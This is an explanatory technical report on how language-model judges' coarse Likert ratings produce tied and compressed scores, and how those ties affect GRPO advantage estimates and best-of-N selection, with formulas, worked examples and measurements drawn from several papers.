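# Score resolution and tied rewards when language models grade answers on short scales

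## How a judge's rating becomes a training reward

Score resolution is how finely a grader's marks distinguish one piece of work from another. A teacher who marks out of 100 can make finer distinctions than one who marks pass or fail, though she may not use all the marks available. Resolution also matters in training large language models, because developers now often have one language model, the *judge*, grade the answers of another, the *policy*, and then train the policy on those grades. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a number for each (the *reward*), and shifts towards the kinds of attempts that received higher rewards.

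Some tasks don't need a judge, because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against tests, and assign a reward of 1 or 0. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that this approach has worked well for mathematics and code, but that much real-world work has no similar way to check answers. For example, a good answer about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis includes a sensible dose, a reason for it and a warning about giving too much, but it can be worded in so many ways that a program can't grade it by comparing strings.

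A common workaround is a separate reward model, a network that learns to score answers from large numbers of pairwise preferences. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need all those comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. A judge is an off-the-shelf language model plus a prompt, so it requires neither the preference data nor the extra training run.

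Judges are also used where a check exists but misses some errors. A check on the final answer gives full reward to a correct result from wrong premises, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, while a judge can at least read the derivation.

### The rating prompt

In the version of the usual method that Gunjal and colleagues call Direct-Likert, the prompt tells the judge to act as an expert evaluator, gives it the user's question and the policy's answer, and asks it to rate overall quality from 1 to 10, "where 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent". The judge must reply with a structured record containing one whole number. The training code rescales that number to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the reward.

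A rating of this kind is a *holistic score*, one number for the whole answer. The judge gives it on a *Likert scale*, a short ordered rating scale like those used in questionnaires, which here usually runs from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. One natural way to rescale a 1–10 rating is to subtract 1 and divide by 9, which turns a 10 into 1, a 1 into 0 and an 8 into about 0.78. The rescaled reward looks continuous but can still take only ten values.

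Prompts differ in how fully they define the scale. The one above defines only the two ends, so the judge has to decide what separates a 7 from an 8. Yang and colleagues grade physics solutions from 1 to 5 and describe every level, from nonsense that violates physical laws (1) to fully consistent reasoning with correct units (5). They also ask for a brief comment before the score. Even these levels can overlap, since level 3 allows "minor mistakes" and level 4 allows "minor algebra/unit issues", and a solution with a dropped factor of two could reasonably get either score.

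Both teams also run a second version, Reference-Likert, in which the judge receives a reference answer along with the one to grade and still outputs one number. Yang and colleagues tell the judge to reward sound reasoning even when it takes a different path from the reference.

In both papers, the holistic judge is a baseline that the proposed method has to beat. This is a reason to treat their conclusions about how well the judge performs with some care, but not their descriptions of how it works.

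### One rating or a sum of verdicts

Another kind of judge-made reward is easy to confuse with the holistic score because both can start from the same checklist. For each question, Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write a list of criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The bicarbonate question has seven, including the correct formula, a recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and an explanation of why a partial correction is safer.

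There are two ways to turn the list of criteria into a reward. In the explicit method, the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. The weights of the seven bicarbonate criteria add up to 5.3, so an answer that misses only the dosing recommendation earns 4.3/5.3, or about 0.81. In the implicit method, the judge gets the whole list in its prompt and returns one rating from 1 to 10.

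The implicit rating is a single holistic score. The criteria may influence it, but it isn't calculated from them. The explicit reward is the sum of verdicts on individual criteria, so how finely it separates answers depends more on the number of criteria and their weights than on how a judge uses a ten-point scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a separate verdict on each criterion a common configuration for open-ended tasks, and uses the summed reward. This report covers the holistic score, with or without a checklist in the prompt.

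Holistic scoring takes fewer judge calls than scoring each criterion separately. The questions in Gunjal and colleagues' datasets have 7.5 criteria on average, and their training samples 16 answers to each question, so one call per criterion averages 120 calls per question, compared with 16 for holistic ratings. The reason they give for the holistic, or implicit, version is that nobody has to tune the weights by hand. It also gave them their strongest trained models overall.

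### One step of GRPO

A reward is a number attached to an answer, and a training algorithm has to turn it into a change in the policy. Most of the work on judge rewards discussed so far uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. One GRPO step works as follows.

1. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt. These form the *response group*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, Gunjal and colleagues 16, Zhang and colleagues 8.
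2. The judge scores each answer separately, and the code rescales each score into a reward.
3. The code computes the mean reward of the group and subtracts it from each answer's reward.
4. It divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. The training update makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

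Steps 3 and 4 together give the formula on which everything later depends:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean is the average reward over the response group. The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. ε is a tiny positive constant that keeps the division well behaved when the standard deviation is close to zero. *DeepSeekMath* omits ε, but later versions of the formula include it, such as those in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) and in Dai, Dai and colleagues' *EQPO* (2025). The result, A_i, is the *advantage* of answer i, or how much better it did than a baseline.

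If a judge rates four answers 6, 7, 8 and 9, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Rescaling the ratings to between 0 and 1 first doesn't change the advantages (ε aside), because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. If the answers to another prompt are rated 7, 8, 9 and 10, the answer rated 8 has an advantage of −0.45, so training discourages it, even though an 8 was reinforced in the first group. The advantage depends only on how a rating compares with the others in its group.

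The update operates on *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. For each one, the code divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the version that sampled the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Increasing the product raises the token's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1 in a single step, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model.

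In the standard form, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a sound opening paragraph less likely if the answer is rated poorly and a blunder more likely if the answer is rated well. There is little alternative with a holistic score, because one number for the whole answer doesn't show which part deserved it. The policy can therefore learn only from differences between answers in a group.

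### The group mean against a learned baseline

GRPO's baseline is the group mean. The older alternative, still widely used, is the *learned baseline* of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO modifies. PPO trains a second network, the critic or value model, alongside the policy. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, the critic predicts the expected value of the current state, and the advantage comes from comparing the actual reward with that prediction. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 for a prompt and the judge's rating comes to 0.8, the advantage in the simplest case is +0.2, whatever rewards the policy's other answers to that prompt received. GRPO can't compute an advantage for the same 0.8 until the rest of the group has been scored.

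The objections to using a critic are largely practical. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a heavy memory and computing load. It is also hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* points out that usually only the last token of an answer receives a reward, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. *GRPO-λ* (2025) adds that the critic starts out less prepared than the policy, because developers often initialise it from a reward model that never learned to predict this particular policy's average reward, while the policy has already been well trained in pretraining.

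The group mean also has drawbacks. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that it requires several answers per prompt for every update, and that an average over so few answers is a noisy estimate of the policy's long-run average reward. One variant, the leave-one-out baseline, compares each answer with the average of the others only. This only multiplies each answer's difference from the group mean by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group. For 16 answers, the factor is about 1.07. Both baselines give each answer the same sign and rank, and both depend only on the scores in the group.

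### Best-of-N: the same scores without training

Developers also use judge scores without changing the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field's statistics, describes this as using the scorer to rerank answers instead of using it as a training objective. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a larger N raises the expected reward of the chosen answer but requires more computation, since the policy must also generate the answers that are discarded.

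Zhang and colleagues had two judges choose among 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers. The chosen answer beat a single sampled answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers and 17.2 points with 40. A stronger language model graded the results, so the figures measure agreement with a better judge, not with people. The survey warns that with any imperfect scorer, choosing among more answers also makes it easier to find one that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

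*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four candidate answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking the best yields 0.90, and picking at random yields about 0.74 on average. The benefit of selection comes entirely from telling the first answer apart from the other three. A judge that rates all four highly because it correctly recognises an easy prompt does not help choose between them.

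Best-of-N uses the scores only to pick the top answer, so scores of 9 and 8 lead to the same choice as scores of 9 and 3. GRPO also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Neither method uses the general level of the scores, but both rely on the judge to give different scores to different answers to the same prompt.

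## How few values judges use, and how often answers tie

A judge on a 1–10 scale can give ten different ratings, but the answers to any one prompt usually share two or three of them. The *nominal scale length* is the number of values on the scale, such as 5 for a 1–5 scale or 101 for a 0–100 scale. The *effective resolution* is the number of values a judge actually uses to separate answers to one prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) illustrates the difference with two judges that rate the same answers from 1 to 5. One uses all five values, while the other gives only 3, 4 or 5.

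A *tie* occurs when two answers to the same prompt receive exactly the same score, and the *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs within response groups that tie. In a *uniform group*, every answer gets the same reward. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The eight answers make 28 pairs, and the six that earn 0.8 form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The group isn't uniform, because two answers earn less than the others.

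*Score compression* means that scores crowd into a small part of the scale, usually near the top. It often comes with ties, but either can occur without the other. A judge that puts every answer between 80 and 95 on a 0–100 scale can still use 16 different whole-number scores. If a judge on a 1–10 scale gives half the answers a 1 and the other half a 10, its scores span the whole scale, but half of all pairs tie. Stretching a compressed range doesn't break ties. Landesberg proves that any strictly increasing rescaling keeps the answers in the same order and leaves equal scores equal.

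### A judge that never ties and adds nothing

Adding random decimals to a judge's scores raises their resolution without adding any information about quality. If a judge rates answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the code adds a random decimal between 0 and 0.99 to each rating, two answers will almost never tie. With enough digits, the effective resolution can be as large as anyone likes. An 8 still beats a 7, because the decimal can't close a gap of a whole point, and the order of two 8s is random.

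A coarse judge can also be accurate. If a judge only passes or fails answers and is always correct, it ties at least half of all pairs on average when passes and fails are equally common, but every difference in its scores is real. Resolution is how often scores differ, while accuracy is whether the better answer gets the higher score. A low tie rate is therefore little evidence of a good judge until someone has checked the order of the answers that don't tie.

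### The arithmetic of ties

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the judge gives an answer the score k with probability p_k, and that it scores each answer independently. Three quantities then follow:

- chance that two answers tie = Σ p_k²
- effective resolution = 1 / Σ p_k²
- chance that a group of G answers is uniform = Σ p_k^G

The first formula holds because both answers get the score k with probability p_k × p_k, and the sum covers every score they could share. The third formula extends this from two answers to G. The second is the reciprocal of the tie probability. A judge that used n levels equally often would tie 1/n of all pairs, so this reciprocal is the number of equally used levels that would produce the same tie rate. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure instead of a count of distinct values, because a count gives a score used once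 the same weight as one used thousands of times.

Suppose a judge gives 10% of the answers to a prompt a 7, 80% an 8 and 10% a 9. Two answers tie with probability 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01, or 66%. The effective resolution is 1/0.66, or about 1.5 levels, although the judge uses three values on a ten-point scale. The probability that all eight answers in a group get the same score is about 0.8⁸, or 17%. For a group of 16, it is about 3%.

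Small changes in how tightly scores cluster make a large difference to the number of uniform groups:

| Shares of the answers at each score | Tied pairs | Effective resolution | Uniform groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at each of ten scores | 10% | 10 levels | almost none |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 37.5% | 2.7 levels | 0.4% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 66% | 1.5 levels | 17% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 81.5% | 1.2 levels | 43% |

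The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and pooling answers from different prompts can make a judge seem to use more score levels than it does. If a judge gives every answer to an easy prompt an 8 and every answer to a hard prompt a 6, it uses one level per prompt, and every pair of answers to the same prompt ties. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two prompts makes the judge seem to use two levels, and only half of all pairs tie. The pooled tie probability can't exceed the average tie probability within prompts, because averaging several distributions spreads them out.

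The tie rate also varies a lot from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained small policies with groups of eight answers, using rewards summed from verdicts on separate criteria. In their standard setup, 26% to 38% of pairs tied and 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were uniform. In one of those runs, the tie rate was 36.3% and 7.3% of groups were uniform. If every prompt had the same distribution of scores, a tie rate of 36.3% would allow at most 0.363⁴, or 1.7%, of groups to be uniform, so ties are concentrated on certain prompts. These rates don't carry over to a holistic score, which has fewer possible values than a weighted sum of verdicts, but there is no obvious reason for holistic ties to be spread more evenly.

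### Twelve judges on a five-point scale

The broadest measurements of holistic ratings come from Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They drew 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and had 12 models rate both answers. Three of the models were trained specifically as judges. Each model used both a 1–5 and a 1–10 scale, with a description of every level but no reference answer. It rated each answer ten times at temperature 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output.

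The judges' ratings of the same answer varied. Girrbach and colleagues compared each rating with the mode, the score that the judge gave most often to that answer. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, matched their mode 70–80% of the time, while the least consistent, including Llama 8B, matched theirs 40–50% of the time.

The scores were also compressed. On the 1–10 scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8, and rejected answers averaged only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. The printed 1–10 prompt contains a leftover line asking for a number between 1 and 5, but averages above 5 show that these judges followed the ten level descriptions, which call a 7 "strong" and an 8 "very good". The ratings weren't necessarily too high, because a rejected answer is only worse than the one it was paired with and may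 still be good. The problem for training is that chosen and rejected answers received such similar scores.

Girrbach and colleagues don't report tie rates, but they report two agreement rates whose difference is the tie rate. *Strict agreement* is the share of pairs in which the judge gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred. *Lenient agreement* also counts ties as correct. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B had 92.6% lenient and 50.1% strict agreement, so it tied 42.5% of pairs. Subtracting its lenient agreement from 100% shows that it put 7.4% of pairs in the wrong order. The table shows the same calculation for six of the twelve judges.

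| Judge (1–5 scale) | Chosen answer higher | Tied | Rejected answer higher | Right order among untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 57% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |

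On a five-point scale, the twelve judges gave both answers the same score in an average of about 53% of the pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. Llama 70B had the lowest tie rate and InternLM2.5 the highest.

The tie rate alone isn't enough to compare judges. The two Llama models tied almost equally often, but when they separated two answers, the larger model was right 87% of the time and the smaller one 57%, not much better than guessing. Noise probably explains part of this. A judge that gives an answer its most common score half the time will give two copies of the same answer the same score in at most about half of cases. Llama 8B may therefore have kept its tie rate to 43% as much through random variation as through any ability to tell answers apart, like the judge with random decimals. If Llama 70B broke its ties at random, its strict agreement would rise from 50% to about 71%, because half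 of the tied pairs would come out right by chance, and its wrong orderings would rise from 7% to about 29%.

These pairs differ somewhat from those in a training run. Preference datasets often pair noticeably different answers, whereas GRPO compares several attempts by one policy. Those attempts should tie at least as often, though Girrbach and colleagues didn't measure this.

### GPT-5 on a hundred-point scale

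Landesberg measured ties in a setting closer to best-of-N. The benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four serious candidate answers to each. Three came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100, at temperature 0 and without explanation. The data also include a reference label between 0 and 1 for each answer, which Landesberg treats as its true quality.

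GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 values on the scale, and 66.5% of pairs tied. The reference labels tied on 16.1% of the same kind of pairs. By the formula above, GPT-5's tie rate amounts to about 1.5 levels per prompt.

Ties occur mainly because the judge gives nearly all the answers to any one prompt the same one or two of the 20 values. Landesberg attributes the ties to the small number of values, but if a judge used all 20 equally often, only 5% of pairs would tie. In Landesberg's own simulation, with the judge's noise held fixed, cutting a continuous score down to 20 levels lowered the gain from best-of-4 selection only from 57.6% to 54.9% of what was possible.

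An ordinary check on the judge would not have revealed this, because the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 over all answers, which many developers would accept. To measure how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores and its labels before correlating them, and the correlation fell to 0.27. The overall correlation is higher because some prompts have better answers than others, and both the scores and the labels reflect that. These differences between prompts make up 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the labels, but they don't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt.

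The practical measure is *recovery*, or how much of the possible gain over a random choice the judge's choice achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

GPT-5 recovered 21%. In the earlier example of four answers, where the best is worth 0.90, that recovery would raise the average quality of the pick from about 0.74 to about 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a random choice.

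Ties are only part of the reason. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time, so it disagreed with them on about a third of those pairs. Breaking the ties without improving the judgement would not have fixed that. Landesberg gives a real example of the problem with random decimals, from a test that adjusted five judges' scores using answer length. This broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but the judges' agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to which answer was better.

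Landesberg reports that the top score was tied in 99% of prompts in a sample of 500, but this figure needs caution. In the worked example above, where 66% of pairs tie, about 70% of groups of four would have a tied top score. Reaching 99% with a similar share of tied pairs would require all four answers to tie in at least about a third of prompts and two or three to share the top score in almost all the rest, which would be unusual.

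The results also vary by judge. Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts, and recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.70. A weak result for one model on one scale therefore doesn't establish a limit on what judges can do. For all five, though, the correlation was higher overall than within prompts.

### Other counts of the values in use

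Gondara and colleagues found a similar pattern in three more recent judges, which rated 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their ratings were multiples of five. They used one value nearly 3,800 times. Pooled over all prompts, their scores were equivalent to 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.

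Part of that difference comes from pooling scores across prompts, which counts differences between prompts as resolution. Each prompt had about four answers, and in 40–47% of cases the same judges still left two or more of them tied for the highest score. The answers also came from a variety of models, so they probably differed more than the answers in Landesberg's benchmark, most of which came from one model.

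A language model judge can use a wide range of scores when the task calls for one. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge rated how well answers followed individual principles on a scale up to 100, and its scores took more than 90 distinct values. At most 1.5% of the scores were 100, and about a fifth of those for rejected answers were below 10. Fine distinctions may be easier when scoring one principle than when rating a whole answer, however, and the count of distinct values pools many different questions.

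### Why scores cluster

Girrbach and colleagues give the best-tested explanation for why judges use few values and often tie, which is that the output format asks for a single whole number on a bounded scale, chosen with some randomness. Gondara and colleagues kept the answers and the rest of the prompt fixed and changed only the format, from a yes/no verdict to a 1–5 rating, a 0–100 score and two kinds of comparison. Across the 15 combinations of format and judge, the format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the choice of judge explained 0.4%. Some of this effect is arithmetic, because a yes/no judge has to tie at least half of all pairs. Girrbach and colleagues also found that scores calculated from a judge's internal probabilities often rank answers better than the number it writes, so the written number leaves out some of what the model has computed.

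A judge that leaves two-thirds of a 0–100 scale unused seems to be writing familiar numbers out of habit, since the format can't explain the gap. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for such a habit in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on scales with unusual endpoints, rescaled everything to 0–100, and counted how many ratings moved more than 10 points from those on an ordinary 0–5 scale. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of ratings moved, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A judge that kept writing 7 for a good answer would produce this difference, because 7 is full marks on the first scale but only 80% on the second. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, where a 2 is 95% of the way to the top, 12.1% moved. The pattern fits a preference for round numbers, although these shifts alone don't show which numbers the judge wrote.

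Another explanation is that the judge has no other answer to compare with. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers seem strong when read on their own, so a judge has little reason to mark one down. They didn't test this by adding a second answer to the rating prompt. Landesberg's experiment comes closer to a test. When GPT-5 saw two answers that it had tied, it usually picked a winner, and usually the right one. But the new prompt also asked for a choice between A and B instead of a number, and it discouraged ties, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

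The third explanation, that judges are generous by default, holds for some tasks but not others. GPT-5-mini's ratings of its own answers to 500 difficult chat prompts averaged 97.4% of the maximum on Kim and colleagues' 0–5 scale. If it gave only whole numbers, at least 87% of the answers received a 5. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored 977 essays from ENEM, a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1000. But only one judge was more lenient than the human graders, by 30 points, and the harshest was 189 points below them. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below.

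These judges compressed the scale towards the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found compression away from the top, in ratings of writing traits such as grammar and cohesion. In the human labels, 36.3% of ratings were at levels 4 and 5, while none of five related judges put more than 9.3% of any trait's ratings there. The paper considers whether the judges fall back on a population norm, but concludes that its data don't separate this from other causes of compression. Crowding therefore seems to be more general than generous scoring, and where the scores crowd depends on the task and the judge.

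The wording of the scale may also matter, although this is conjecture. In the 1–5 prompt that Girrbach and colleagues used, a 5 requires a "flawless" answer, and a 4 covers an answer that follows the instruction well but may lack depth, completeness or precision. Most competent answers fit the description of a 4, so a judge that follows the prompt will give them the same score. The researchers didn't vary the descriptions separately from the length of the scale.

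A lack of reasoning before the score is a less likely cause of ties. Girrbach and colleagues had their judges write detailed feedback first and Landesberg's judge gave only a number, yet both tied at high rates. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to think step by step on 300 prompts, its accuracy at picking the best answer fell from 39% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and none of the three consistently produced fewer ties. However, leaving the critique out raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% in one of their eight settings, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

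### Equal answers and hidden differences

Some ties are correct. If two answers are equally good, a judge should give them the same score, and a judge that never ties must be inventing differences. The tie rate mixes these cases with ties that hide a real difference:

tie rate = q × (share of equal pairs that tie) + (1 − q) × (share of unequal pairs that tie)

Here q is the share of pairs in which the answers really are equally good. A perfect judge would give tied scores to exactly those pairs, so its tie rate would be q. Without an estimate of q, we can't tell whether a tie rate of 30% is too high or too low.

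Landesberg's benchmark allows a rough estimate of how many ties hide a difference in quality. GPT-5 ties on 66.5% of pairs, and the reference labels tie on 16.1%. Even if GPT-5 tied every pair that the labels tie, the other 50.4 points, or at least three-quarters of its ties, would come from pairs with different labels. The true share of hidden differences is probably lower, because few readers would notice the difference between answers labelled 0.70 and 0.69, and noise in the labels can give equally good answers different scores.

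Every pair in Girrbach and colleagues' data has a chosen and a rejected answer, so every tie counts as a missed difference. The 42.5% for Llama 70B is an upper limit on its real misses, because GPT-4 may have chosen arbitrarily between two equally good answers. Reference graders also give ties when their format allows it. In the dataset that Gondara and colleagues used, GPT-4's scores leave two or more answers tied for best in 28% of prompts.

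Equal answers are probably more common in GRPO, where one policy writes all the answers in a group. Landesberg ran a pilot in which one Llama model answered each of 24 prompts four times and GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers. The tie rate was 69.4% and recovery only 2.2%. However, the pilot was small, and the stronger model that supplied the reference labels may have separated answers that a person would call equal.

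## What ties and compressed scores do to advantage estimates

GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a response group, so every tie removes a difference it could have learned from. Suppose eight answers have true qualities of 8.4, 8.3, 8.1, 7.9, 7.7, 7.6, 7.4 and 8.6, with a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.39. Nobody can measure quality this precisely, but these invented values let us check the ratings. A judge that assesses every answer correctly but has to reply with a whole number gives six 8s, one 7 and one 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table lists the answers from best to worst, with the GRPO advantage that each would get from its true quality and from its rating.

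| True quality | Advantage from true quality | Rating | Advantage from rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | +1.52 | 9 | +2 |
| 8.4 | +1.02 | 8 | 0 |
| 8.3 | +0.76 | 8 | 0 |
| 8.1 | +0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.9 | −0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.7 | −0.76 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.6 | −1.02 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.4 | −1.52 | 7 | −2 |

Six of the eight answers get an advantage of zero, so their ratings don't make them more or less likely during training. The answers worth 8.4 and 7.6 now tie, although they are 0.8 points apart. The answers worth 7.6 and 7.4 are only 0.2 points apart, but their advantages differ by 2 because the boundary between a 7 and an 8 falls between them.

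Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group of eight add up to eight unless all the rewards are equal, so ties concentrate the update on fewer answers without weakening it as a whole. The best and worst answers account for 58% of the total when the advantages are computed from the true qualities, and all of it when they are computed from the ratings. Those answers therefore get larger advantages than their true qualities warrant.

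An accurate judge that rounds never places a worse answer above a better one, but it can still give a better-than-average answer a negative advantage. Suppose the same judge were 0.3 points more generous to every answer. With exact scores, the advantages would stay the same because the mean would also rise by 0.3. With whole numbers, the ratings become three 9s and five 8s, so the top three answers get +1.29 each and the other five get −0.77. The answer worth 8.1 is better than average, but training now discourages it as much as the worst answer in the group.

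### Uniform groups

If the eight answers had differed half as much, with qualities from 7.7 to 8.3, all of them would have received an 8. Each reward would then equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the rewards would contribute nothing to the update. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model would remain, pulling the policy back towards its starting point. Eight 2s have the same effect as eight 9s, so the policy learns no more from a prompt on which it always fails than from one on which it always succeeds.

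In the earlier example of a judge that gives 80% of the answers an 8, the uniform groups waste roughly one judge call in six. That share may grow with training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, sampled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly on each prompt and counted the meaningfully different answers. The average fell from 5.28 before GRPO training to 2.08 after. Similar answers aren't always equally good, but they are more likely to get the same rating.

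A group of tied answers can still change the policy if the baseline comes from outside the group, because their advantages are equal but not necessarily zero. If a PPO critic predicts a rating of 7.5 for a prompt and all eight answers get an 8, each answer has an advantage of +0.5 in the simplest case. If the critic predicts 8.4, each has an advantage of −0.4.

The same is true of a running average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace the group's mean and standard deviation with the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards from users with similar tastes. They show that the resulting advantage has two parts:

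advantage = (σ_G / σ_p) × (GRPO advantage) + (μ_G − μ_p) / σ_p

μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the current group, and μ_p and σ_p are those of the past rewards. In a uniform group the first part is zero, but the second remains. If past rewards averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, each answer in a group of eight 8s would get +0.5.

An outside baseline only partly helps when every answer in a group gets the same score. An equal push on all eight answers makes them more likely relative to answers the policy didn't sample, which is useful if these eight were better than its usual attempts. But if the policy earns an 8 on this prompt nearly every time, an accurate critic will predict an 8, and the advantages will return to zero. An inaccurate critic would give every sample the same push, and those pushes would cancel out over many samples. Either way, the baseline doesn't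 separate the answer worth 8.4 from the one worth 7.6.

### Why compression alone changes little

A compressed score range is less of a problem for GRPO than it looks. If one judge gives six answers an 8 and two a 9, and another gives the same six a 1 and the other two a 10, GRPO computes the same advantages from both sets of scores, −0.58 for the six and +1.73 for the two.

This follows from the formula. Let p be the share of answers with the higher of two scores, and let d be the gap between the scores. The higher-scoring answers lie (1 − p)d above the mean, the others lie pd below it, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other removes d:

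- advantage of the higher-scoring answers = √((1 − p)/p)
- advantage of the lower-scoring answers = −√(p/(1 − p))

Adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the ratings were 9 and 8 or 9 and 3.

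A judge that never gives less than a 7 can therefore be as useful to GRPO as one that uses the whole scale, if it separates the same answers by the same relative gaps. Real judges may not do this. A judge might compress only the top of the scale, giving answers worth 6, 8 and 10 scores of 6, 8 and 8.5. The middle answer's advantage then rises from zero to +0.46, so training reinforces an answer that was only average for its group.

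Compression can also cause ties if it happens before the judge rounds. In the case above, where the eight qualities ran from 7.7 to 8.3, a judge could have produced the same uniform group by underestimating the differences between the original eight answers by half. So whether compression does harm depends on whether the judge still gives different answers different scores.

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division and use only the difference between the reward and the group mean. Gao and colleagues name two of them, Dr. GRPO and DARLING, the second of which is Li and colleagues' method. In these versions compression does shrink the update:

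| Ratings in a group of eight | With division: higher, lower | Without division: higher, lower |
|---|---|---|
| six 8s, two 9s | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 |
| six 1s, two 10s | +1.73, −0.58 | +6.75, −2.25 |
| seven 8s, one 9 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 |
| eight 8s | 0 | 0 |

The last column is in rating points. If the judge compressed the scores in every group by the same factor, a developer could compensate with a larger learning rate and a weaker drift penalty. But if it compresses scores more on some prompts than on others, no single setting suits every prompt, and the prompts where it spreads its scores most will dominate the update.

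### When the judge's score is only part of the reward

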